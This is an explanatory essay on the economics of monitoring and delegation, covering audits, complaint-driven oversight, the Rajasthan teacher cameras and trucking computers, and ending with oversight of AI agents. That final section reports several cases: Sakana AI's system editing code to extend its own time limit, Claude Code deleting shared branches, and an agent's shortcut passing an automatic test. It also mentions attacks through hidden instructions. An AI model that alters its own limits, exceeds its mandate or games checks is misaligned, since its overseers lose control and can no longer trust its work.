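If the officer keeps good records, the manager can wait for the results before deciding which files to open. Dye's *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* studies a principal who sees the agent's output and can then pay to learn more about the agent's actions. In a variety of settings, the best policy is "lower-tailed", which means she always investigates when output falls below a cut-off and never otherwise, rather than investigating at random.

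Reviewing only the orders that turn out badly can deter carelessness with a smaller penalty than random checks require. Suppose 10% of a careful officer's orders turn out badly, compared with 50% of a careless one's. A manager who opens the file after every bad result reviews 10% of a careful officer's orders but catches a careless officer on 50% of his. If she instead reviewed a random 10% of orders, she would catch him on only 10%. If carelessness saves him effort worth 1 per order, a penalty of 2 is enough to deter him when she reviews every bad result, while random review would require a penalty of 10.

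The careful officer also benefits from a policy like this, because the file can show that a bad result was due to bad luck. Mookherjee and Png found that audits should be random, but in their model the principal reacts to what the agent reports, whereas in Dye's she sees the output herself.

Poor results are a good trigger for review only if mistakes reliably produce them. In the earlier case, a mistake costs 50 if the manager finds it and 400 if she never does. Suppose also that 5% of good orders look bad. If 90% of mistakes produce visibly poor results, reviewing only the files that look bad costs about 1.8 per order, slightly less than the 2 for reviewing every file. If only half of mistakes are visible, the cost rises to 4.6. Reviewing only the files that look bad costs more than reviewing every file once fewer than about 87% of mistakes are visible, and more than prior approval once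 fewer than about 72% are.

Misconduct can even improve an agent's recorded results. In the study by Nagin and colleagues, fundraisers who invented pledges looked more productive than honest ones, so a manager who investigated only poor performers would have missed them. An officer who takes a bribe to overpay for reliable parts may also have an excellent delivery record.

### Waiting for somebody to complain

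The people affected by a decision often notice a mistake before the principal does. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies. With "police patrols", Congress examines a sample of the agencies' work on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it sets up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and steps in when they do.

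Cameron and Gordon (2021) explain in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that Congress might sensibly prefer fire alarms because other people do the work of gathering information, and an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave. A Congress that does little routine monitoring has therefore not necessarily given up oversight. But its members may also prefer fire alarms for political gain. According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), routine monitoring takes time and effort and brings little political reward, while responding to an alarm makes headlines. Congress's preference for fire alarms is therefore weak evidence that they catch more mistakes.

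People complain only when they know they have lost something. Suppose the workshop wants the premium brand whether or not it needs it. It will complain if the officer wrongly buys the plain brand, but not if he wrongly buys the premium one. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) analyses this problem for officials who hand out benefits. For example, a patient wants the treatment even if it is not worth its cost, and a guilty suspect does not object when the police let him go.

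The official also has an incentive to give in. Let the officer be 80% sure that the plain brand is right. If he buys it, there is a 20% chance that he is wrong and that the workshop will complain. If he buys the premium brand, he is probably wrong but nobody will say so. Assume that he pays the same penalty whenever an investigation finds a mistake, and let r<sub>C</sub> be the share of complaints the manager investigates and r<sub>N</sub> the share of premium orders she investigates although nobody complained. He follows his own judgment if

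0.2r<sub>C</sub> ≤ 0.8r<sub>N</sub>.

If she investigates every complaint, she must therefore also check a quarter of the premium orders. Or she could investigate only 40% of complaints and check 10% of premium orders. Prendergast finds that organisations facing this problem do best to ignore some justified complaints and check more cases nobody has complained about. They also take longer over decisions. If an officer waits until he is 95% sure, he has less to fear from a complaint, and the manager needs to check only about 5% of premium orders even if she investigates every complaint.

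Complaints work better if the person making them wants what the principal wants. In *Consumers and Agency Problems*, Prendergast (2002) finds that feedback from such people improves decisions, while feedback from people with different aims can do enough harm to justify restricting it. The manager can rely on the workshop for complaints about faulty parts, but might listen to the finance department about unnecessary luxury.

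People with strong interests may also complain too often. Cameron and Gordon describe how a judge on an American appeals court can alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling by dissenting from it. But if the judge's views are extreme, he may dissent over minor departures that the Supreme Court would rather let pass, and the Court may start to ignore him. A losing supplier who protests after every tender may be ignored for the same reason.

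An audit trail can make complaints more useful because the manager can check them against it. In Cameron and Gordon's model of elections, challengers can inform voters very well about an incumbent's failings, but only if voters can verify the claims with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as false. If a supplier claims that the officer ignored a cheaper quote, the manager can settle the matter in minutes when the quotes are on file.

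Some harm goes unnoticed because it causes neither complaints nor poor results. If the officer pays 3% too much on every order and shares the money with the supplier, the workshop gets its parts and the supplier is happy, but the company loses money without knowing it. Only someone who opens files without a particular reason is likely to find the pattern, so the manager still needs to review a random sample of the records.

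### When the record makes the agent conform

An audit trail shows the manager what the officer did as well as how it turned out. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) presents a model in which information about results helps the principal, but information about actions can lead an agent who cares about his reputation to ignore what he knows.

His numerical example can describe an officer deciding whether to change supplier. Changing is right half of the time, and half of all officers are able. When changing is right, an able officer always gets the right impression, but when staying is right, his impression is right only half of the time. Other officers' impressions are right half of the time in both cases. No officer knows whether he is able, but each wants the manager to believe that he is.

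If officers follow their impressions and the manager sees both the decision and the result, she should draw these conclusions:

| What the officer did | Which choice was right | Chance that he is able |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changing | 67% |
| Changed | Staying | 50% |
| Stayed | Staying | 50% |
| Stayed | Changing | 0% |

Whichever choice turns out to be right, an officer who changes looks at least as able as one who stays. An officer who privately thinks that staying is right will therefore change anyway. Once every officer changes, they are right only half the time and the manager learns nothing about their ability.

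If she sees only whether the decision turned out well, she puts the probability that he is able at 60% after a success and 33% after a failure. He therefore wants to succeed, so he follows his impression and is right 62.5% of the time. She gets better decisions and learns something about his ability.

The problem arises only when one choice makes the agent look much more able than the other. If an able officer also recognised at least 75% of the cases in which staying is right, officers could follow their impressions even with the manager watching. The record would then help her judge them without doing harm. Prat also assumes that pay does not depend on results. A large enough bonus for good results would give the officer a reason to make the right choice even when it looks less impressive.

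An officer is less tempted to conform if he expects his manager to see the results, because the choice that looks impressive may fail. Prat infers that actions should not become public before their consequences do, and notes that Sweden releases the working papers behind a government decision only once the decision takes effect. Waiting for the results conflicts with a manager's need to find serious mistakes quickly. She could check early for obvious errors, such as a wrong quantity, and wait for the results before judging the officer's ability.

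The overseer may find it hard to wait before reviewing the record. Once the agent has made his choice, she always gains by looking, and she gains most in the cases where she should have promised not to look.

Seeing the results can also hurt the principal when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, as Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency*. An officer who wants to be right as often as possible will choose a supplier with a 90% chance of delivering, even if a failure would cost the company twenty times what a success would save.

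The evidence for Prat's argument is only suggestive. He cites a 1992 study by Lakonishok and co-authors in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds despite closer oversight. Pension fund managers had to explain their strategies to professionals, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at yearly returns. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

### Photographs of teachers in Rajasthan

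A record may have little effect if nothing depends on it. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, studied village schools in Rajasthan, India, run by the charity Seva Mandir. Each school had one teacher and closed whenever that teacher was absent, which was 44% of the time at the start. The schools were remote, and the charity could visit only occasionally. It scolded teachers who were often absent and threatened to dismiss them, but this had little effect.

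The charity gave cameras to the teachers in 57 randomly selected schools, while 56 other schools served for comparison. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped each picture with a date and time that the teacher could not alter. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

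The photographs determined the teachers' pay. A teacher with a camera earned 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days' work and another 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in the comparison schools earned 1,000 rupees a month however often they came.

The researchers measured absence in both groups through unannounced monthly visits. Over 30 months, teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the others. When a school was open, teachers in the two groups were equally likely to be teaching, so those with cameras did not make up for the extra days by doing less in class. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. After two and a half years, 26% of them had moved on to government schools, compared with 16% in the comparison group.

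Few teachers cheated. The researchers could compare the photographs with a same-day visit in 1,337 cases, and a teacher had left between two valid photographs in only 4% of them.

The experiment introduced the cameras and the new pay together, so comparing the schools cannot show which one improved teacher attendance. Later evidence suggests it was mainly the pay, although an earlier paper on the same experiment was titled *Monitoring Works*.

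Some of this evidence comes from the end of the month. A teacher who had come on only 5 days and had 5 left could not get beyond 10, so coming to school would earn nothing more that month. The camera still recorded every absence, but attendance among these teachers jumped only when the next month began and coming to school could raise their pay again. There was no such jump among teachers who had already passed 10 days.

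Duflo and colleagues also built a model of how teachers choose which days to work, and estimated it using data from the camera schools alone. With the bonus removed, their preferred version predicted that teachers would work 12.9 days a month, the same as teachers in the comparison schools worked. Teachers in the camera schools worked about 17. On this estimate, the pay explains the whole difference and the daily record had no separate effect. But the result depends on the version of the model. The simplest version predicted only 1.3 days without the bonus.

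The result may also reflect how the charity used the photographs. It dismissed nobody during the study, even though some teachers were absent for almost entire months, so teachers had little to fear from the record beyond lost pay. An employer who dismissed people for repeated absence might get more from the cameras alone. J-PAL warns that daily photographs could be hard to introduce for government teachers, who usually have more political power than teachers in informal schools.

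## How does cheaper monitoring change the best arrangement?

Technology can make monitoring cheaper, as the cameras in Rajasthan did by giving the charity a daily record of schools it could otherwise visit only occasionally. In the simplest cost model, the principal should then monitor more. If the purchasing officer gets 1% of orders wrong and a mistake costs 100, the manager should check nothing while a check costs more than 1, and every order once it costs less. If errors compound as strongly as in the earlier example, she should increase her checking gradually, from no orders when a check costs 4 to a third of them at 3, two-thirds at 2 and all of them at 1.

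These calculations treat the officer's error rate as fixed. If he reacts to checks, or has a bias or initiative of his own, the guess is often wrong.

### Less misconduct, but no more checking

In the inspection game, the manager cannot commit to a checking rate, and the officer decides how often to take bribes. Suppose the officer gains 1 from a bribe and loses 19 if the manager catches him, and she saves 10 for each corrupt order she catches. The table shows what happens when the cost of a check falls from 1 to 0.1.

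| Cost of a check | Orders checked | Orders with a bribe | Manager's cost per order | Her cost if she could commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.005 |

When the cost of a check falls to 0.1, misconduct eventually falls by nine-tenths, but she ends up checking no more often than before, because her checking rate depends only on what the officer gains and loses. At first he still takes bribes on 10% of orders, so a check saves her 1 on average, and she starts checking more. He responds by taking fewer bribes, and her checks find less. They settle when 1% of orders are corrupt, because a check then saves her exactly what it costs.

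The number of bribes caught is a misleading measure of the new checks. At the old price, 50 checks per 1,000 orders would find about five bribes. At the new price, a tenth of the old one, checking at the same rate would find one bribe per 2,000 orders. The lower price is the reason the checks would catch a tenth as many bribes.

Cheap checks also make commitment less valuable. At the old price, a manager who could commit would save 0.95 per order, which might well be enough to pay for an outside auditor with a fixed contract. At the new price, she would save less than 0.10.

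Making checks more accurate reduces the share of orders she checks, whereas making them cheaper leaves it unchanged. If checks costing 1 exposed only half of the bribes, she would check 10% of orders and he would take bribes on 20%. If they exposed every bribe, she would check 5% and he would take bribes on 10%.

### A sudden move to escalation

In the running case, the officer always wants to order 0.12 too much, and the manager's loss is the square of the error. If her rule has to be a cap, with or without an escape clause, her choice depends on whether a check costs more than his squared bias, 0.0144. If it does, she lets him order freely up to 1.38, and he escalates nothing. If it costs less, she sets a small default order, and he escalates whenever the right order is above 0.5 + 2√φ, where φ is the cost of a check. The share he escalates is therefore 1 − 2√φ.

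| Cost of a check (φ) | What he can order without asking | Share escalated | Manager's loss, including checks | Officer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0145 | Anything up to 1.38 | 0% | 0.0121 | 0.0046 |
| 0.0143 | 0.62 | 76% | 0.0120 | 0.0155 |
| 0.0100 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.0087 | 0.0151 |
| 0.0025 | 0.55 | 90% | 0.0023 | 0.0145 |
| 0.0001 | 0.51 | 98% | 0.0001 | 0.0144 |

The officer's loss is the square of the gap between the order he wants and the order he gets, assuming that asking adds no loss of its own.

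The escalated share jumps from 0% to 76% when the cost of a check falls by about 1%. It then rises slowly but never reaches 100%, since full review is never the best rule. The change is abrupt because his bias is the same on every order. If it were larger on large orders, she would start by checking those and extend the checks to smaller ones as the cost fell.

The manager gains almost nothing when she first switches to escalation, but the officer's loss more than triples. He used to decide most orders himself, and now he has to ask about three-quarters of them. Aghion and Tirole point out that delegation also helps to recruit and keep agents, because a principal can pay less for a job that comes with more authority. If the manager had to make up a fifth of the officer's loss in higher pay, escalation would not be worthwhile until a check cost less than 0.012, even if she adjusted her limits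 to suit. If she had to make up all of it, the cost would have to fall to 0.0072, half of his squared bias.

Rules that check only middling orders make the jump in checking smaller. The improved version of Halac and Yared's rule, which has the officer escalate 24% of orders, beats the plain cap even when a check costs 0.021. A manager who can commit to such rules would therefore start checking at a higher cost per check and increase her checks in smaller steps, from 24% of orders to 56% and then to at least 84% under the cap with an escape clause.

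If she can check at random and credibly threaten to punish lies, the result resembles the inspection game, and cheaper checks save her money without changing how many she makes. She has to check 5.8% of orders to keep the officer honest, whether a check costs 0.01 or 0.0001.

### When cheaper monitoring makes the principal worse off

In the cases so far, cheaper monitoring has never hurt the manager. It can hurt her if the officer has to search for his information, because he searches less when he expects her to investigate too. Aghion and Tirole note that a change in her cost of monitoring has an ambiguous effect on her payoff.

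In the earlier example, the best supplier for each of them is worth 1, and the officer's favourite is worth α to her on average. Suppose monitoring with intensity E now costs her kE²/2, so a lower k means cheaper monitoring. She monitors with intensity E = (1 − α)/(k − α) as long as k is above 1, and the officer's initiative is 1 − E.

| Monitoring cost (k) | Monitoring, α = 0.8 | Initiative, α = 0.8 | Her payoff, α = 0.8 | Monitoring, α = 0.2 | Initiative, α = 0.2 | Her payoff, α = 0.2 |
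|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

When the monitoring cost k falls from 4 to 1.2, the manager with a congruent officer (α = 0.8) loses more than a quarter of her payoff, while the one whose officer has very different interests (α = 0.2) gains about 70%. The results differ because the first manager relied more on her officer to begin with. The value of his discoveries to her falls from 0.70 to 0.20. Her own discoveries bring in only 0.44 more, and she spends 0.14 more on monitoring. The second manager has little to lose because her officer's discoveries were worth only 0.12 to her. Her own bring in 0.59 more, well above the extra 0.30 she spends on monitoring.

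A slightly lower monitoring cost hurts her only if congruence is above a threshold, and that threshold rises as monitoring gets cheaper. It is 0.38 when k is 4, 0.44 when k is 2, and 0.6 when k is 1.2. When monitoring is already cheap, she relies less on the officer, so she has less to lose from a further fall in his initiative.

Once monitoring is very cheap, she can do without his information. When k is below 1 in this example, she investigates everything, he stops searching, and she gets the full benefit of any further fall in the cost. With a congruent officer, her payoff therefore drops to about 0.49 when k is just above 1 and returns to 0.76 only when k is below about 0.5. Each improvement in her monitoring may leave her worse off for a long time before further improvements make up the loss. With the costs that Aghion and Tirole assume, her knowledge would also gradually replace the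 officer's, though never completely.

A manager in the middle of this range can protect herself by giving up the right to overrule a congruent officer. If his favourite is worth as much to her as hers is to him, she then gets 0.80 at all three of the higher monitoring costs. Handing over authority gains her only 0.04 when k is 4, but 0.25 when k is 1.2. She could also use the time she saves to supervise more officers, which would again leave her less attention for each one.

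Aghion and Tirole argue that head office should require a higher return from activities it keeps under direct control than from those it has handed over, because direct control takes up head office's attention, which does not appear in any activity's accounts. If supervision comes to take little attention, the gap between the required returns should shrink.

### A worker who has to check an AI system

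In these models, the principal checks the agent's work. In many offices, the agent now has to check work an AI has done for him, and his employer sees only the result. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model this in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. The employer, which they call the institution, cannot control whether the agent uses the AI or how hard he checks its output.

The worker delegates a task with probability d and puts effort s, between 0 and 1, into verifying the output. If he finds an error, he redoes the task himself. He chooses d and s to maximise

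U = Gp − L(1 − p) − cost,

where p is the chance that the task succeeds, G is what he gains from success and L is what he loses from failure. The chance of success is

p = (1 − d)w + d[a + (1 − a)D(s)w].

Here w is his own success rate, a is the AI's, and D(s) is the chance that he notices an error. The terms cover his own successes, the AI's successes, and AI failures that he notices and then puts right. If running the AI is free and verification costs him s, his cost is

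(1 − d)C + d[s + (1 − a)D(s)C],

where C is the cost of doing the task himself. The institution's payoff has the same form, but it has more at stake and bears only part of his effort cost.

For any given level of checking, his payoff is linear in d, so he delegates either always or never. He therefore does the task himself, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks.

In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure, and bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. The worker's chance of noticing an error is 1 − 1/(1 + 2vs), where v is his skill at checking and s is the effort he puts into it. A higher v makes monitoring cheaper for him because he finds more errors with the same effort. The table shows results for a worker whose cost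 of doing the task is 1.5.

| Checking skill (v) | What he does | Effort spent checking | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if he has no AI | Does the task himself | None | 3.00 | 7.05 |
| 0.1 | Delegates without checking | None | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| 0.3 | Delegates and checks | 0.62 | 3.33 | 6.53 |
| 0.5 | Delegates and checks | 0.77 | 3.70 | 7.58 |
| 1.0 | Delegates and checks | 0.75 | 4.24 | 8.68 |

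The worker with a skill of 0.1 gains 0.10 from the AI, and the institution loses 2.15. Delegating lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, so he loses 1.4 from the drop but saves 1.5 in effort. Success is worth 26 more than failure to the institution, so it loses 2.6 from the same drop and gains only 0.45 from his reduced effort. He delegates because he bears all of the effort but only part of the harm from an error, not because he has made a mistake or overrates the AI.

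If doing the task lowered this worker's payoff by 1.3 instead of 1.5, he would do it himself, because he gains from delegating only when that figure is above 1.4. At 1.4 he is indifferent between the two, but the institution's payoff falls by more than 2 when he switches. He moves gradually from delegating without checking to delegating with checking, putting very little effort into checking at first and more as his skill improves.

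An improvement in the worker's checking skill can even harm the institution. A faster worker, who loses 1 unit of payoff by doing the task, does it himself until his checking skill reaches about 0.35. He then starts to delegate, and his checking effort jumps from zero to 0.75. He still misses about 65% of the AI's errors, so the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 7.0, and it recovers only when his skill reaches about 0.39. An improvement in the AI can do more harm. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a fast worker with a checking skill of 0.1 delegates the task without checking, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

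If the institution can observe checking, it can pay workers to do it. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, the slower worker starts checking at a skill of 0.13 instead of 0.16. If his skill is 0.3, the institution's payoff rises from 6.53 to 6.78 after paying the reward. The institution could instead offer a larger bonus for success, which would stop some workers from delegating carelessly, but it would also have to pay the bonus to those who were already doing the task themselves.

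If workers find it awkward to hand over a large part of their work, some delegate only part of it and the switches become less sharp. The main result holds under this and several other changes to the model. If workers overrate the AI, careless delegation becomes more common.

The evidence for the model is thin. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* applies it to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both with and without an AI's output. The clinician was completely right on 17 cases without the AI and 15 with it, and took about a third less time per case with it. The AI alone was right on 14. This looks like the example, where the worker saves effort and accuracy falls, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. The paper presents this as an illustration of how to fit the model to data, not as a test of the model.

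### More checking, more delegation and more central control

Cheaper monitoring can change both who makes decisions and how many of them the manager checks. She may keep the same division of work and check more, as in the cost model at the start. She may hand over decisions she used to keep, because she can now catch misuse. Or she may use what she learns from monitoring to make the decisions herself.

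Cheaper monitoring can increase both checking and delegation. Suppose the officer could earn a bribe of 40 on a very large order but would instead lose 19 if caught. The principal must then check 68% of such orders to deter him. If she places these orders herself, her poorer knowledge costs her 1 per order. When a check costs 2, deterring him costs 1.36 per order, so she keeps the decision and has nothing to check. When a check costs 1, deterring him costs 0.68 per order, so she delegates the decision and checks 68% of the orders.

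Cheaper monitoring can also let him act before she reviews his work. In the earlier comparison of approval and later review, she had to approve orders first if she read the files only once a month. If software lets her read each file the next day, mistakes cost her only 0.6 per order, while waiting for approval costs 2, so she should let him act without waiting.

Central control has the opposite effect. When k fell to 0.4 in the supplier example, the manager made every choice using her own information, and the officer stopped searching. He lost his influence even though he had done nothing for her to punish.

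The number of checks may rise in all of these changes, so counting checks cannot tell them apart. It is more useful to ask which decisions the agent can now make alone and whether the principal uses her information to judge or direct him.

### On-board computers in American trucks

American trucking firms began installing on-board computers, which came in two kinds, in the late 1980s. Trip recorders stored a truck's speed, its hard braking and when its engine started and stopped. The firm could read these records only after the truck returned, so it could learn whether the driver had been speeding or taking unauthorised breaks, but could not redirect him. More advanced systems also reported the truck's position and had a nearly immediate data link to the dispatcher, who assigns trucks to loads.

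Before this, a dispatcher could reach a driver by radio only within about 25 miles. Drivers further away stopped to telephone every three or four hours, so a dispatcher with a new load often did not know which truck was closest or would be free soonest. Mobile phones helped during the 1990s, but coverage had gaps and the dispatcher had to take the driver's word for where he was.

Hubbard (2003), in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, used US census data on individual trucks to measure how much the computers helped. In 1997, trucks with the advanced systems covered 13% more loaded miles in each period of use than trucks without computers. Hubbard attributes this mainly to better dispatching, and finds little evidence that stronger incentives for drivers led to fuller use of trucks. He estimates that the computers raised the use of capacity across the industry by about 3%, worth about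 $16 billion a year. About three-quarters of the benefit came from trucks that carried goods long distances in ordinary trailers, because dispatchers had found it hardest to arrange return loads for them.

Firms chose which trucks to equip, and they may have chosen the busiest ones. Hubbard reduces this problem by measuring a truck's loaded miles while it is away from its base separately from how often it goes out. A firm has a reason to buy a computer for a truck it expects to be busy, but the computer cannot by itself create more trips. Because the comparison is not an experiment, some of the 13% may still reflect differences between the trucks or their routes.

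The measure may also miss some benefits of better incentives, since a driver who stops speeding may save fuel and wear without carrying more freight. An earlier study, *The Demand for Monitoring Technologies* (Hubbard 2000), found that the incentive benefits of monitoring were high where drivers were tempted to take perks, where their effort mattered, and where insurers valued proof of how they drove. The computers were therefore useful for checking drivers, but the large gain in capacity came from central control, which let dispatchers send trucks where they were most needed.

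On-board computers also changed who owned the trucks. A driver who owns his truck pays for any damage he does to it, so he has a reason to take care even when nobody can watch him. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that drivers were more likely to own their trucks on long hauls than on short ones. Driver ownership fell as on-board computers spread, and it fell most on longer hauls. Once a firm could see how a distant driver drove, it had less need to make him own the truck. This fits the idea that firms delegate more when misuse is easier to catch, since more drivers drove trucks they didn't own. But those drivers also gave up the independence of ownership, so monitoring did not simply increase their authority.

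The computers' two functions had opposite effects on whether companies moved goods in their own trucks or hired a carrier. According to *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2002), the features that improved drivers' incentives pushed hauls towards companies' own fleets between 1987 and 1997, while those that improved the allocation of trucks pushed them towards hired carriers. Hired carriers look for loads from many customers to fill their trucks, so better information about where the trucks are is especially useful to them. A study that combined the two functions as "monitoring technology" could have found no change in who carried the goods, even if both effects were large.

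### Information moves authority down, communication moves it up

A similar distinction applies to computers in factories. In the earlier model of problem-solving, the officer solved more problems alone when he was easier to teach, and escalated more when it was easier to ask questions. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) tested both predictions on manufacturing plants in the United States and Europe.

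The same wave of technology can reduce the decisions made in one job and expand those made in another. A century ago, an ambassador might have had to decide on war or peace because he could not consult his government in time. Cheap communication let governments make those decisions themselves. A nurse with good diagnostic information, by contrast, can now treat many complaints that once needed a doctor.

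In the factories, they looked at decisions that head office might leave to a plant manager, such as hiring, investment, new products and marketing, and at those a plant manager might leave to production workers, such as which tasks to do and how fast. The information technology for plant managers was enterprise resource planning, software that combines a firm's data on orders, stocks, deliveries and finances in one system. For production workers, it was computer-assisted design and manufacturing. The communication technology was the company's internal data network.

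Plant managers had more autonomy where firms used the planning software, and production workers had more where firms used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Information technology was also associated with a wider span of control, meaning that more people reported to the plant manager. Both plant managers and workers had less autonomy where firms had internal networks. The theory does not clearly predict how networks affect the span of control, and there is no clear pattern in the data.

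These are associations, and a firm that already trusts its plant managers might be more willing to buy software for them. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for differences in technology that had little to do with how firms were organised. For the planning software, they used a plant's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the first major supplier started, because new technology tends to spread outwards from its origin. For networks, they used differences in national telecommunications regulation, which raised the price of networks in some countries and mattered most in industries that rely heavily on them. The results became stronger when they used these measures. Distance from Walldorf could still be related to management style for other reasons, although the comparisons allow for differences in workers' education.

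The planning software can give head office, as well as the plant manager, more information about the plant, which makes the result harder to interpret. Bloom and colleagues report survey evidence that the software mainly makes information easier to acquire rather than easier to communicate, and they consider this the most important explanation for plant managers' greater autonomy. But head office might also have given plant managers more authority because it could now spot a bad decision quickly. Under either explanation, plant managers would have more autonomy where firms use the software, so a researcher would have to compare plants where only the plant manager can see the data with plants where head office can see it too.

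## How far do these results apply to AI agents?

Suppose the manager replaces her purchasing officer with an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with many steps, such as comparing quotes and then placing an order. Some of the earlier results apply without change. A check is still worthwhile only if it costs less than the expected harm from an unchecked order, and a spending cap still limits how much a bad order can cost. But the models of deterrence, initiative and escalation were about people, and several of their assumptions are doubtful for software.

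A manager who sets a cap for an AI agent has to keep the cap where the agent cannot change it. A purchasing officer can rarely rewrite his own spending limit, but a software agent may be able to. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

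### What an AI agent has to lose

Random checks deterred the purchasing officer from taking bribes because he had something to lose if the manager caught him. An AI agent has no wages or career to lose. The manager can switch it off or replace it, but there is little reason to expect that possibility to make it more careful. If it has nothing to lose, checking only some of the orders will not deter it.

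Most of an AI agent's mistakes don't resemble bribery. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the safety checks on its coding agent, gives four reasons such an agent might do something dangerous. It may try to help by doing more than the user would approve of, misjudge the consequences of an action, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not then seeing the last of these in practice. Excessive helpfulness is closest to the purchasing officer's bias, since the agent does more than the user wants even when it understands the task. In one case, a user asked Claude Code to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program), and it started deleting the shared copies as well.

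Sampled review of an AI agent therefore works mainly by finding and correcting faults. Checking 50 of the 1,000 orders was enough to stop the officer from taking bribes on any of them. But if an AI agent gets 2% of its orders wrong, the same 50 checks find only about one of the 20 mistakes.

Incentives can still matter before the manager starts using the agent. Developers train agents by rewarding some outputs over others, so checks that feed into training can change what the agent does later. Penalties can also influence the companies that build or use agents. Air Canada, for example, was liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares.

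Other differences favour closer monitoring. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an officer searched less when he expected his manager to overrule him. An AI agent with fixed instructions has no such reason to search less, and it is unlikely to take offence at being controlled. Its manager can also build a check into the software that runs before every order, which makes it easier for her to stick to an announced rule. She still has to pay for the checks and wait for them, but they reduce the agent's effort less than they would a human's.

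### Copies share their faults

If a company employs 20 purchasing officers, each has his own habits, so a manager who checks one learns little about the others. Twenty copies of an AI agent with the same instructions have largely the same habits. If she finds a fault in one copy, she can correct it in all of them, but until then every copy makes the same mistake.

When the copies share faults, checking a small sample can be worthwhile even if the all-or-none rule implies checking nothing. Suppose the copies place 20,000 orders a month, a check costs 2 and a mistake costs 100. There is a 10% chance that the latest update has introduced a fault that spoils 1% of orders. The expected error rate is therefore 0.1%, below the 2% needed to justify checking an isolated order. Checking nothing costs 2,000 on average, and checking everything costs 40,000. Checking only the first 300 orders costs 600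 and has a 95% chance of finding the fault if it exists. If the manager can repair it before the other orders go out, her expected total cost is about 700.

If she spread 300 checks over 20 officers whose faults were independent, each officer would get 15. She would then have a 14% chance of catching at least one mistake by a particular officer who gets 1% of his orders wrong.

A small sample will probably miss a fault that only a rare kind of order triggers. If the trigger appears on a popular supplier's website, many copies of the agent may make the same mistake on the same day. The software that placed forty bad orders before the monthly review had this kind of fault.

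The checker may also share the agent's faults. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its actions and an automatic checker misses 11% of them. If the checker is equally likely to miss every kind of mistake, about 0.55% of actions are mistakes that get through. But if half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it misses all of those and 11% of the rest, so the figure rises to about 2.8%. A manager who tests the checker only on mistakes it can recognise will not detect this higher rate.

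Average quality can also hide shared faults. *Minimal Oversight* simulates a workflow in which several branches depend on the same earlier step and later merge. The shared dependence lowers average quality by less than 1%, but when the shared step fails, quality at the point where the branches merge falls by 29%.

### Checking at machine speed

The legal scholar Noam Kolt uses the economics of agency to argue that conventional incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work for AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act very quickly and on a large scale. A monthly review may come too late, and a manager who checks the records sooner may not understand them.

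The records can be long. In an example from Passi and Singh, a team of five AI agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. Reading the messages at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour.

Checking only the answer is faster, but it can miss a bad method. At a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers noticed the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

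One answer to Kolt's concern is to have software do the checking. Another is to make fast checks unnecessary. A limit on what the agent can access works however fast the agent acts, and the manager can review an action later if she can easily undo it. Claude Code combines these approaches. In its automatic mode, it can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review the edits and restore earlier versions. Software checks most other actions, such as running commands or using outside services, before they take effect. This follows the earlier rule for choosing between approval and later review.

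### Claude Code: from human approval to automatic checks

Claude Code writes and runs software on a user's computer, so it can delete files or send data elsewhere. In its original default mode, it asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file, which is close to full review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

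Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users were careless. The same article reports that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. They evidently object to some proposals, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

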